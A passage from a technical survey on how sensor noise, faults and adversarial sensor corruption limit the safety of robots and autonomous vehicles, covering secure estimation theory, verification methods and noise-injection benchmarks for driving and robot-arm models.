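| Random dynamics, θ above 1 (Athans and colleagues) | Yes, for mean-square error | The bound holds for any command, even with perfect sensing |
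| Multiplicative sensor noise (Ding and colleagues) | Linear controllers above √(1 + 1/σ²), every controller above some higher growth factor | Memory and nonlinearity help a little, up to an unknown point |
| Sensor-information bound (Majumdar and colleagues) | Yes, for the given sensor, actions and surroundings | The proof never uses the form of the policy |

Both kinds of limit can apply to one robot, and a bound on every policy then limits how much better software could reduce the failure rate. Suppose a drone with the five-ray sensor collides on 35% of its flights. No software could bring that rate below 21%, so a better pipeline could remove at most 14 percentage points. To go lower, the drone's designers would need a better sensor or a task that allows a second look.

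## Worst-case analysis when an adversary chooses the disturbance

Theorems about random noise depend on the probability of each disturbance, which is of little use in predicting what an attacker will do. Suppose a collision happens only if a sensor overestimates a gap for 20 frames in a row. If the errors are independent and each is equally likely to be an overestimate or an underestimate, such a run occurs about once in a million attempts, and 10,000 random simulations have only a 1% chance of containing one. An attacker who controls the sensor can cause such a run on the first attempt.

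Averaging also fails against an attacker, although it works well against independent noise. An attacker who adds 50 m to one of 25 sensor readings shifts the mean by 2 m, and could just as easily add 500 m. For this reason, *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) rejects both the assumption in stochastic control that disturbances follow a probability distribution and the assumption in robust control that they stay within a bound. It assumes only that the attacker controls a limited number of sensors.

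### How many corrupted sensors a robot can tolerate

Three noiseless sensors measure the same gap of 30 m. If an attacker changes one reading to 45 m, the median is still 30 m. If the attacker changes two readings to 45 m, the median is 45 m. No other rule could reliably recover the true gap, because the readings fit both a gap of 30 m with two corrupted sensors and a gap of 45 m with one. The robot can still tell that something is wrong because uncorrupted sensors would agree, so the attacker must corrupt all three to go unnoticed.

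The median of redundant sensor readings protects a robot only if the software uses it. On Qantas flight 72, faulty data from one of three units was enough to pitch the aircraft down.

Fawzi and colleagues extend this reasoning to any linear system:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state, each row of C describes one sensor, and e is what the attacker adds to the readings. The attacker can add any value to a corrupted sensor's readings but can't change the other sensors' readings. The equations leave out known commands, which don't affect the result.

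By the theorem, an estimator can recover the true state despite any q corrupted sensors if and only if every pair of different possible states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point.

To see why, suppose some nonzero state z affects only 2q sensors, and split them into two groups of q. In one scenario, the true state is 0 and the attacker makes group 1 report as if the state were z. In the other, the true state is z and the attacker makes group 2 report as if the state were 0. All sensors give the same readings in both scenarios, because group 1 reports z, group 2 reports 0, and the remaining sensors are unaffected by z, so no estimator can be right in both. Conversely, if two different states can produce identical readings with q corrupted sensors each, then their difference affects at most 2q sensors.

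The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) gives an equivalent condition that Shoukry and Tabuada published in 2016. The state must remain observable after any 2q sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining sensors' readings over time still determine it. No system can therefore tolerate the corruption of half or more of its sensors.

Sensor attacks are easier to detect than to correct. According to *Linear system security* (2017), an attacker must corrupt at least δ sensors to avoid detection, where δ is the system's security index, but only δ/2 to prevent correction. In a system with seven sensors and an index of five, the attacker needs five sensors to stay hidden but only three to make the true state unrecoverable.

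The kinds of sensors matter as much as their number. For example, a car might use four sensors in total to track its gap to a stationary vehicle and its closing speed.

| Gap sensors | Speed sensors | Corrupted sensors the car can correct | Corrupted sensors needed for an undetectable attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Extra speed sensors don't protect the gap estimate, because two states that differ only in the gap always produce the same speed readings. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems reach the highest possible tolerance, which would be one corrupted sensor out of four. But "almost all" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries, whereas real sensors tend to measure one or two quantities each and leave zeros elsewhere in the matrix, as in the first two rows of the table.

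A feedback loop can sometimes make up for this. If a local controller with trustworthy readings makes the car slow down in proportion to the remaining gap, the speed readings also carry information about the gap. A remote supervisor who receives the four readings over a vulnerable link could then correct one corrupted sensor, even with two sensors of each kind. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a suitable local controller exists for any system that the actuators can fully control, and that using one leaves almost complete freedom to choose how fast the system responds.

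They also show that if some controller can stabilise a system despite corrupted sensors, an estimator can recover the state. The 2q condition therefore limits stabilisation by any controller, including a neural network with no separate estimator. A task that doesn't require the full state may need fewer uncorrupted sensors.

The straightforward way to check the condition is to compute the rank of up to 2^p matrices for p sensors, or about a million for 20 sensors, and a much faster general method is unlikely to exist. Finding the smallest set of corrupted sensors that explains the readings is also computationally hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose an estimator that minimises the sum of the sensors' discrepancies, which is quick to compute. With three identical sensors, it returns the median. However, it can fail where an exhaustive search would succeed. If one of the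 three sensors reports on a scale three times as large as the others, its discrepancy outweighs the other two combined, and corrupting that sensor alone moves the estimate.

The theorem also assumes linear dynamics, no noise and a set of corrupted sensors that stays the same. The last assumption is reasonable if taking over a sensor is slow compared with the estimator. The limit on the number of corrupted sensors is harder to justify when sensors share a weakness. Three satellite receivers that all accept the same false signal provide no more redundancy than one. Physical attack tests show better than theory which combinations of sensors an attacker can corrupt.

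*Sparsity in control problems* lists noise and nonlinear dynamics as open problems for estimators that update with each new reading, even when the attacker adds a constant error. Such an error can be hard to identify because, if part of the state can stay constant, as the gap does when both vehicles are stationary, an offset in every sensor that measures it looks exactly like a different true value. This is why an undetected 2 m bias was so damaging in the braking example.

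### Alarms on unexpected readings

Many systems sound an alarm when a reading is too far from the filter's prediction. In the noiseless theory, the threshold could be zero, because untampered readings would match the prediction exactly once the filter's state estimate was correct. Real sensors are noisy, so the threshold has to be high enough to tolerate ordinary errors.

Suppose the difference between a reading and its prediction normally has a standard deviation of 1 m. With a threshold of 3 m and 20 readings per second, noise alone sets off a false alarm about every 19 seconds. To reduce this to one a day, the engineer has to raise the threshold to about 5 m.

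An error below the threshold can still do harm because it shifts the filter's estimate and therefore its next prediction. If the filter's weight K on each new reading is 0.1 and the threshold is 3 m, readings that all differ from the prediction in the same direction can shift the estimate by almost 0.3 m per frame without triggering an alarm. At that rate, the shift would use up the 1.4 m margin from the braking example in five frames, or a quarter of a second.

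Adding up the differences over time makes slow drift easier to detect, but uncompromised sensors have small biases and persistent errors too, so this test also needs a threshold above zero. Any alarm has this problem because it depends only on the readings. If a sequence of readings from uncompromised sensors doesn't trigger the alarm, the same sequence won't trigger it when an attacker produces it.

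Comparing two independent sensors gives a stronger guarantee than comparing a sensor with the filter's own prediction, which limits how fast the estimate can drift but not how far. If the two sensors agree to within 3 m and the adversary has corrupted at most one of them, the corrupted sensor is wrong by at most 3 m plus the other sensor's own error. An engineer can add that amount to the safety margin.

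### Randomised actions

Randomising a robot's actions may help against an attacker who benefits from predicting them, but it gains nothing against chance disturbances if the robot can use its full history of readings and actions. A randomised policy is equivalent to drawing one deterministic policy at the start and following it throughout. Its expected reward is an average over those deterministic policies, so at least one of them must do at least as well as the average.

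A robot without memory can do better with a random policy than with a deterministic one. For example, a robot might carry parcels between two rooms whose exits look identical. It has to turn left out of one room and right out of the other, and a wrong turn brings it back to where it was. If it always turns left, it succeeds at most once. If it tosses a coin at each exit, it succeeds half the time, and if it knows where it started and remembers its last turn, it always succeeds. Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan published an example of this kind in 1994.

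Suppose a robot can use either its radar or its camera before a manoeuvre, and an attacker can corrupt one of them. The manoeuvre is safe 90% of the time if the robot uses an uncorrupted radar, 60% if it uses an uncorrupted camera, and never if the sensor it uses is corrupted.

| Robot's policy | Safe if the attacker corrupts the radar | Safe if the attacker corrupts the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Always radar | 0% | 90% |
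| Always camera | 60% | 0% |
| Radar with probability 40%, otherwise camera | 36% | 36% |

An attacker who knows a fixed policy can always defeat it. The mixed policy is safe at least 36% of the time under any attack, and no other mix guarantees more. It uses the radar less often than the other sensor, even though the radar is better, because an attacker would rather corrupt the radar. With no attacker, always using the radar is safe 90% of the time and the mixed policy only 72%, so randomising reduces safety when attacks are rare.

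The 36% also depends on the attacker not seeing the draw before choosing a sensor. A pseudo-random generator with a secret seed is enough to hide the draw. A robot that can compare both sensors and stop safely whenever they disagree doesn't need to randomise in this game. Randomising is more useful for robots that can check only one source in time or, like an aircraft in flight, can't stop.

### Planner failures from small perception errors

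A driving system can receive an enormous number of error sequences, compared with only two attacks in the game. An early approach was to search for dangerous sequences in simulation. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, tested two planners in five urban and highway scenarios. They first fitted a random error model to the output of a real object detector, then tuned the driving system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples per scenario. At 95% confidence, zero collisions in 100 samples is still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

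The search started with a large error, removing each vehicle from the planner's input to find out which ones mattered. It then narrowed down the period for which a vehicle had to be missing to cause a failure. Finally, it restored detections and added small position and orientation errors, keeping a change only if the perception score rose and the planner still failed.

Most of the resulting sequences scored above the 99th percentile of the detector's own results, even though each caused the planner to fail. In one left-turn failure, perception produced 389 correct detections and a single miss, with an average position error of 6 cm. Standard perception scores weight an error the same whether or not it comes just before a collision. In some cases the search also misled the tracker by clustering position errors in time and shifting them step by step.

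These results are upper bounds on the smallest error that can cause a failure. They don't measure how often such failures would occur by chance. Sadeghi and colleagues found that the sequences were fairly likely under their error model, but small random changes to a sequence often removed the failure, and they could not calculate the total probability of the dangerous sequences. They also did not test whether a planner that received the detector's uncertainty would have avoided the collisions.

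### The smallest noise that causes a failure

A search that finds no failure does not prove that smaller errors are safe. In *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024) compute the smallest sensor error that can make a neural controller fail from a given state. Their controllers choose from a short list of actions, and at each state a verification program finds the smallest error that would make the network pick each one. The algorithm builds a tree of action sequences and always extends the branch that needs the least noise. The first branch to reach a failure therefore needs the lowest peak error of any failing sequence, to within 0.01% of each sensor's range.

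One test used a neural network version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Errors of 0.63% of each input's range, or about 2.3 degrees for the other aircraft's bearing, were enough to cause a collision. When only the bearing had errors, about 5 degrees was enough. In a formation-flying task, the smallest sufficient error was 7.1% of the input ranges, or less than 100 feet in the sensed positions.

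For a simulated cart that balances a pole, the exact minimum for a successful attack was 1.6%. Three existing attack programs that Krish and colleagues ran on the same problem first succeeded at 1.65%, 13.2% and 14.7%. An engineer who tested the controller with only the weakest program would have overestimated its tolerance by a factor of nine.

The minimum is exact only for one starting or final state and a perfect simulation model. The 0.63% figure is the lowest value from a sample of collision states, so an untested state could have a lower one. The number of action sequences grows quickly with time, and Krish and colleagues limited the cart-pole runs to 15 steps.

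Restricting the controller to a short list of actions also matters. The original controller can choose any rudder and throttle setting, and when the errors from the formation task were replayed on it, the aircraft came close to the collision distance but never collided. This doesn't prove that the original controller is safer, because the algorithm had chosen those errors to defeat a different network.

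The percentages also don't apply to every controller with the same sensors. The networks act on each reading directly, with no filter to combine it with earlier ones. Every failure needed errors at more than one time step, and most of those in the two aircraft tasks needed errors at more than three-quarters of the steps. A filter would easily reject a single spike but might follow errors this persistent. The calculations don't include a filter, so they don't test this.

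### Guarantees under bounded estimation error

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can handle continuous actions. It works backwards from failure to find every state from which some sequence of disturbances leads there. The standard method assumes that the controller knows the true state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, instead fix the controller and let an adversary choose the error in its state estimate at every moment, within a set bound. For each starting state x, they compute

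V(x) = the smallest future value of l, under the worst sequence of errors

where l measures the distance from failure. The controller is safe from every state with V above zero.

Lin and colleagues' first example is an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and estimates its position and heading from camera images. It fails if it strays 10 m from the centre line, so l is 10 minus the sideways distance. They set the error bound to cover a chosen share of the errors the camera software made on simulated test images. From the chosen starting position, the aircraft was provably safe for 20 seconds when the bound covered up to 99.68% of those errors.

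The guarantee holds only if every error during the 20 seconds stays within the bound. In testing, the error exceeded the bound on about one image in 310. If the camera supplied ten images per second and large errors occurred independently, there would be a 47% chance of at least one in 20 seconds. One large error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the guarantee would no longer cover that run.

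At 99.7% coverage, the original controller was unsafe. Other controllers of the same form that weighted the position and heading estimates differently stayed safe with the same errors, so the failure could have been avoided without a better camera. A controller that gave too much weight to sideways position overcorrected when the estimate was wrong, while one that gave too much weight to heading drifted off course while its estimates indicated that it was aligned.

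Random tests were misleading in a second example, a rover driving among obstacles in the dark. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 trajectories from each state on a grid, with random estimation errors. The results settled after a tenth of the samples, suggesting that more testing would add little, but they missed many unsafe states that the exact calculation found.

The taxiing calculation is exact except for the error introduced by the grid, because the controller is a simple formula. For a neural controller, Lin and colleagues use upper and lower limits on its output, which can label a safe state unsafe but never an unsafe state safe. In a simplified rover test, a widely used alternative tool produced unsafe regions 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs, and the gap widened as the prediction extended from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. The grid restricts the method to problems with few variables. With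 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points and six need a trillion.

Both examples reduce the camera to a bounded error in the state estimate. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, include the images in the analysis. No equation describes how a camera turns a scene into pixels, so they train a neural network to generate the image for each state. They then compute a region that must contain every trajectory of the combined system from a set of starting states. The adversary picks the starting state, and there is no added sensor noise.

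In one test, a car with uncertain braking strength approached a stopped vehicle at 6 to 6.4 m/s from 6 to 8 m away. It had to stop within 3.5 m of the vehicle without hitting it. After 800 seconds of computation, the best method left 55.55% of the starting set undecided. An undecided state may be safe, since the computed region includes trajectories that the car could never follow.

Across four test systems, Geng and colleagues attributed an average of 67% to 78% of this looseness to the two neural networks that generate and interpret the images, and the rest to the equations of motion. Even a decided state is certified only for the artificial camera. In the braking test, trajectories with the artificial camera differed from those with the simulator's images by an average of 4.45% of the range of each state variable.

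## Simulation experiments with injected noise

Exact worst-case calculations become impractical beyond a handful of variables, and a modern driving model can have billions of parameters, so researchers usually test large systems by experiment. They take a system that works on clean data, add a known type of noise at several strengths, run the same scenarios each time, and plot performance against noise strength. If nothing else changes between runs, the noise must have caused any consistent drop in performance.

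### How researchers generate the noise

To simulate Gaussian noise, software adds a separate random number to each pixel's brightness, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, and limits the result to the range 0 to 255. *RobustVLA* (2025), which tests models that control robot arms, uses a standard deviation of 70. At that strength, the noise brightens shadows as well as making them grainy. A dark pixel with a true value of 20 would fall below zero 39% of the time, and replacing those negative values with zero raises its average to 39. Averaging many frames would therefore not recover the true value.

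For blur, the software replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Fog is harder because its effect depends on distance, which a simulator knows for every pixel. The usual formula is

I = J t + A (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

where J is the clear pixel, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance and β the density. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use a β of 0.06 per metre for dense fog with a visibility of 50 m. At 30 m, t is 0.17, so an object keeps 17% of its contrast. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses that cross the fog twice, so only 2.7% of the signal survives. If the fog itself scatters back more light than that, the software replaces the object with a false point closer to the car.

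Dropouts are the simplest faults to simulate. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulates dead cameras by turning one, two or four of a car's six images black, and lost frames by substituting an image from one of the other cameras. This substitution produces a different error from that of a system that reuses its last image when a frame fails to arrive, because the reused image is slightly old but shows the right direction.

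An open-loop test on a recording can also make noise look less or more harmful than it is, because steering errors don't change the images that follow. Suppose noise makes a car steer 5 cm too far to the left in every frame. In the open-loop test, the error is 5 cm in each of 100 frames. In a closed-loop test, the errors could add up to 5 m, or the next image could show the car off-centre and the controller would steer back.

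### A driving model that explains its plans

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter driving model. It uses images from several cameras and the car's recent motion to produce a 64-point trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds and a short explanation, for example that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking. They ran the model open-loop on 1,996 recorded scenarios, first with clean images and then under eight perturbations: four strengths of Gaussian noise, two densities of fog, and images at 40% or 160% of normal brightness.

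The main measure is the average distance between the planned points and the car's recorded path. On clean images it was 2.00 m, compared with 6.32 m for a baseline that continues straight ahead at the current speed.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Average error | Explanations that changed | Plans that shifted by more than "5 m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
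| 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

Noise did more harm than fog. Heavy fog, with a visibility of about 100 m, added only 0.09 m to the average error.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj fitted a straight line to the average errors at the four noise levels. The line rises by about 0.05 m for every 10 units of noise and accounts for 95.7% of the variation between the four averages. However, the increases in error from one level to the next grow from 0.06 to 0.09 to 0.14 m, so the true curve may bend upwards, and the line would then underestimate the error at noise levels above 70. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that four points are weak support for a straight line.

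They also argue that the averages hide the danger, because at the strongest noise level 70.6% of plans shifted by more than 5 m, which they describe as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed. This looks like a mistake, because their formula adds up the squared shifts at all 64 points before taking the square root. A total of 5 m therefore corresponds to a typical shift of 5/√64, or about 0.6 m, per point. If the shift grows steadily along the path, it reaches about 1.1 m at the end. The total can't be an average distance between plans, because its mean over all perturbed runs was about 10 m. Clean plans were on average 2.00 m from the recorded path and noisy plans at most 2.30 m, so the two can't be more than 4.30 m apart on average.

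The mildest noise moved almost a fifth of the plans past the threshold, but it barely changed the average error, and those plans did not get worse overall. Some of the shift may be ordinary variation, because the model samples its words partly at random. Each run starts from the same random seed, so identical images always give the same output, but a slight change in the word probabilities can still produce a different sentence. Running the clean images with several seeds would show how much of the shift is unrelated to degraded sensing.

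When noise or fog changed the model's explanation, the plan shifted about five times as much as when the explanation stayed the same. In one typical failure, adding noise to the images changed the explanation from keeping distance from the vehicle ahead to keeping the lane because nothing needed attention. The model reported that the lane was clear with essentially the same confidence for clean and corrupted images, so software that relied on the explanation would have had no sign that it was doubtful.

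Priyadershi and Frtunikj list several limits of their study. Their noise is synthetic and independent from frame to frame, whereas real degradation persists over time. Because the testing was open-loop, it did not capture compounding errors or produce a collision rate. They tested one model, which needs 8 to 15 seconds per frame on a data-centre processor, too slow to drive a car in real time.

The missing collision rate matters because it can rise much faster than the average error. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested several driving systems open-loop on 250 scenarios (5,689 frames) per type of corruption. Simulated fog raised the UniAD planner's average error by 23%, from 0.66 to 0.81 m, and its collision rate from 0.13% to 0.56%. The fourfold increase is a rough figure because the collision rate without fog represents only about seven frames. Fog raised the average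 error of another system, OpenEMMA, by 14% but left its collision rate almost unchanged.

### Robot arms with noisy or moved cameras

Tests of robot arms usually run closed-loop in a simulator. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, changing one condition at a time. On average, image noise and blur lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points, moving the camera lowered it by 62, and starting the arm in a different position lowered it by 60. The drop from noise and blur ranged from 10 points for π0-fast to 70 for Nora.

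Some of that variation comes from the sensors. The model OpenVLA-OFT lost 20 points under noise with a wrist camera and 44 points in a version without one. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models using the wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. A high score under noise can therefore mean that the robot has a good second view.

Moving the camera adds no noise to the image, but it makes the model misjudge where things are. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an even wider gap in a newer model, π0.5, which succeeded in 93.5% of attempts under image noise and 48.5% from new viewpoints. Testing π0.5 only with noise would therefore have missed its main weakness. After a small adjustment based on one demonstration per task, it succeeded in 90.8% of attempts from the new viewpoints, so most of the failures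 from new viewpoints were avoidable with the same cameras.

*StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how success declines as images get worse, using 500 simulated attempts per group of tasks. The table gives the results for the VLA-Adapter model, averaged over several kinds of image corruption, with severity rated on a five-level scale.

| Tasks | Clean images | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
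|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 96.0% | 93.7% | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Identifying objects | 96.8% | 71.0% | 44.1% | 29.3% |

The model and the corruptions are the same in both rows, but at level 3 the robot lost 2 points on one group of tasks and 26 on the other. A single noise threshold for this robot would be misleading because the threshold depends on the task. Severe blur also reduced success to zero in some tests, which the averages don't show.

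### Six cameras under noise, failure and attack

Many driving systems combine images from several cameras into a map of the surroundings as seen from above. Zhuo and colleagues used recorded driving data to test four networks that do this. They scored each network by the overlap between predicted and true vehicle areas, as a percentage of the total area the two cover. One network, BEVFormer, scored 46.7 on clean images.

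| Disturbance | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10%, 20% or 30% of the image's brightness range | 29.0 | 20.5 | 15.2 |
| One, two or four of six cameras black | 31.1 | 27.4 | 23.9 |
| Attack that changes each pixel by at most 1, 2 or 4 brightness levels out of 255 | 29.1 | 21.5 | 14.0 |

The attack uses the network's gradients to determine whether brightening or darkening each pixel would do more harm. With changes of at most one brightness level, it lowered the score as much as random noise with a standard deviation of about 25 levels. Knowing how much random noise a network tolerates therefore helps very little in predicting how it would respond to an attack. However, this attack alters the digital images and assumes that the attacker knows the network's parameters.

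Roughly half of the loss from a dead camera was unavoidable. Losing one of six cameras at random hides at most about a sixth of the vehicles on average. If the network had still interpreted the other five images as well as before, its score would have fallen to about 39. It fell to 31, so the rest of the loss came from how the network handled the black image. The network received that image as an ordinary view of the road, although an all-black image is easy to detect.

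### Graded fog for camera, lidar and radar

Panwar and colleagues distinguish more directly between the effects of lost information and poor software. They generated 666 driving scenes, with about 133,000 frames, in the CARLA driving simulator. Each scene has a clear version and three foggy ones, with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. They trained camera-based vehicle detectors on clear or foggy images and tested them on 7,188 frames per fog level. They scored detection from 0 to 1, with penalties for missed vehicles and false detections.

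| Training images | Clear | Light fog | Moderate fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Fog of the same density as in the test | – | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

In dense fog, the detector trained on clear images found only 25% of the vehicles, compared with 62% in clear weather. A detector of the same design, trained on fog, recovered almost all of the lost score on the same foggy images, so the images still contained information that the first detector had not learned to use. The comparison somewhat favors the second detector, because Panwar and colleagues trained a separate one for each fog density and used the same formula to generate the training and test fog.

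The lidar results look more like a limit on any software. In dense fog, the simulated lidar received almost no returns from beyond about 36 m. Lidar detectors trained on four selections of fog densities all scored about 0.76 to 0.78 in dense fog, compared with 0.90 to 0.93 in light fog. A better detector might exist, but it could not detect a vehicle from which no pulses returned. At 20 m/s, the car in the braking example needs 28.6 m to stop, so a range of 36 m would leave it less than 0.4 seconds to detect an obstacle and apply the brakes.

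Panwar and colleagues left the radar data clean because they assumed that fog doesn't affect radar, whose waves are about 4 mm long, far longer than a fog droplet is wide. The experiment therefore can't show how well real radar copes with fog. Adding radar to a detector that already used cameras and lidar improved its score by about 0.01 at each of the three fog densities, with the smallest gain in dense fog. The simulated radar faced forwards and covered only 43% of the vehicles in range, which may explain why it added so little.

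### Gradual and abrupt decline

The scores of the driving model and the fog detector fell at every step, but in a slightly older experiment, performance dropped suddenly. *Pushing the Limits of Reactive Planning* (Meijer, Pantic and colleagues, 2024) simulated a robot moving without a map through three-dimensional scans of real rooms. The robot measured distances along many rays. Its planner added up a push away from each obstacle and a pull towards the goal, and a neural network helped it out of dead ends. The test ran closed-loop, with every distance multiplied by one plus a random error drawn independently for each ray.

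| Standard deviation of the range error | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, network without memory | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Success rate, network with memory | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

Their main comparison of planners in the same rooms used 100 runs for each planner.

Independent errors on hundreds of rays largely cancel when the planner adds up the pushes, which explains the flat part. Meijer and colleagues don't explain the cliff, but a sudden increase in extreme readings could cause it. With 1,024 rays, as in one of their illustrations, a scan contains on average 0.003 readings below a tenth of the true distance at 20% noise, 1.4 at 30% and 12.5 at 40%. The planner would treat each as an obstacle right next to the robot, and it reacts most strongly to the nearest obstacles. If this is the cause, the threshold depends on the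 tails of the normal distribution as much as on the planner, and noise with the same standard deviation but fewer extreme errors would move or remove the cliff.

The average success rate can fall gradually as noise increases even if the robot fails suddenly in every scenario. Suppose each scenario has its own noise limit, below which the robot always succeeds and above which it always fails. If the limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average success rate falls in a straight line. If they all lie close to 35, it drops from 100% to zero near that level. The individual failures are equally sudden in both cases. To find out whether a robot shows any warning signs before it fails, an engineer has to look at individual scenarios as the noise increases.

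The choice of severity levels also affects the shape of the curve. Zhuo and colleagues darkened images to 85%, 32.5% and 30% of their normal brightness. BEVFormer's score fell by 4.5 points between the first two levels and 2.8 between the last two. The decline therefore appears to slow when plotted against level number, but when plotted against brightness it is about 13 times as steep between the last two levels as between the first two.

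### From a failure curve to a failure rate

Injected noise is good for finding and comparing a system's weaknesses, because the experimenter controls the cause. Estimating how often a robot will fail in service also requires knowing how often each kind and strength of noise occurs there. Suppose a delivery robot fails on 0.1% of trips in clean conditions and on 50% of trips under severe noise. Its overall failure rate is then 0.105% if one trip in 10,000 has severe noise, and 0.6% if one trip in 100 does.

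Priyadershi and Frtunikj present their slope as a formula for assessing deployment risk. It converts noise strength into metres of planning error on recordings, but does not account for how often the noise occurs or the consequences of the error. The samples are also small by the standards of safety engineering. Even if a robot arm succeeded in all 500 attempts, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, and this bound would apply only to the simulated tasks and noise.

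Meijer and colleagues go further in treating success in simulation as evidence of real-world robustness. They call their system "extremely robust" up to 30% noise, which they describe as far above the level of modern distance sensors, and hope it will make cheaper sensors safe to use. But the noise they inject never biases a whole scan in one direction or removes a group of neighbouring rays. A cheap sensor with only 2% scatter could still miss a glass door on every scan, and the robot would then fly into it.

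## How injected noise differs from real sensor degradation

Meijer and colleagues' robot coped with 30% errors in every distance it measured, probably because the errors on different rays were independent and largely cancelled out. Most injected noise is also independent, because the software draws a fresh random number for each pixel, ray or frame. Real sensor errors often persist, affect many readings at once and depend on what the robot is doing.

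Artificial degradation is still useful for controlled tests. According to *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026), recordings of real fog are unsuitable for such tests because they usually lack visibility labels. The paper's experiments instead add artificial fog to clear recordings, at visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 m.

### Averaging 100 readings

Suppose a sensor's distance errors have a standard deviation of 30%. If the errors in 100 readings are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 30% / √100 = 3%. If the sensor instead reads 30% too long every time, the average is also 30% too long, no matter how many readings are taken.

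Many real errors fall between these extremes. A raindrop on a lens distorts one image after another in nearly the same way until it runs off. Suppose the errors in successive frames have a correlation ρ of 0.9, those two frames apart 0.9², and so on. For a long series, the variance of the average is

(σ² / n) × (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

where σ is the standard deviation of one reading and n the number of readings. With ρ = 0.9 the last factor is 19, so 100 frames carry about as much information as 5 independent ones. (An exact calculation for 100 frames gives 5.8.) The average then has a standard deviation of about 12%, but a filter that assumes independence still reports 3%.

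The table applies this to the braking example, in which a car estimates a gap of 30 m and needs 28.6 m to stop. A 30% error in the estimated gap is 9 m.

| Errors in the 100 readings | Standard deviation the filter reports | Actual standard deviation | Chance that the gap is too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9 m | 0.9 m | 6% |
| Correlation of 0.9 between successive frames | 0.9 m | 3.7 m | 35% |
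| One unknown error shared by all readings | 0.9 m | 9 m | 44% |

A planner given the filter's standard deviation would calculate a 6% risk in all three cases. An engineer who knows about the correlation can correct for it, for example by having the filter estimate the persistent error as an extra unknown. A constant offset usually needs an independent reference, such as a second sensor or a landmark at a known distance.

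Testing with independent noise can also favor the wrong design. At 20 frames per second, a filter that averages 100 frames takes five seconds to respond fully to a change. The smoother estimate may be worth that delay when the noise in each frame is independent, but the same delay brings much less smoothing when errors are correlated across frames.

### Errors that many pixels share

Independent pixel noise averages out across an image, but a tilting camera shifts every pixel together. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier, 2026) describes a small robot boat that finds floating bottles with a camera. The software converts a bottle's place in the image into a position on the water, assuming the boat is level. In field data, the boat's pitch varied by up to 2 degrees either way, and the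 detector placed bottles up to 10 pixels off. Errors of this size shift a bottle's estimated position by about 1 m when it is 6 m away, but by less than 0.1 m when it is within 2 m.

If five bottles are in view, a pitch error makes them all seem too far away or all too near, so averaging over the bottles doesn't reduce it. Averaging over several waves might reduce it, but if a heavy load tilted the boat for a whole trip, the error would remain until somebody recalibrated the camera.

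### Errors that follow the scene and the robot's motion

Defocus, motion blur and smoothing by the camera's own software can look alike in a single image. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that defocus depends on the lens and the distance to the object, while motion blur depends on relative movement during the exposure. Software smoothing is often uniform across the image. Becker and colleagues argue that a detector can withstand artificial Gaussian blur and still fail under defocus or motion blur.

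Motion blur matters most for a robot that has to react quickly. Suppose a drone's camera has 30 pixels per degree and an exposure of 10 milliseconds. The image is sharp while the drone hovers, but when it turns at 90 degrees per second to avoid an obstacle, each point smears across 27 pixels. The manoeuvre degrades the drone's view just when it needs to see where it is going. A simulator that adds the same blur to every frame doesn't model how blur depends on motion, so a planner can't learn from it that a slower turn would keep the obstacle visible.

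Lidar errors depend on the objects in view. *A workflow for generating synthetic LiDAR datasets in simulation environments* (Phadke, Dipto and Rana, 2025) notes that dark surfaces can absorb the laser pulse and that highly reflective ones can produce extra, misleading points. If a simulator deletes 5% of points at random, every car keeps about 95% of its points, whereas a real lidar might lose 5% of its points because one black car is almost entirely missing.

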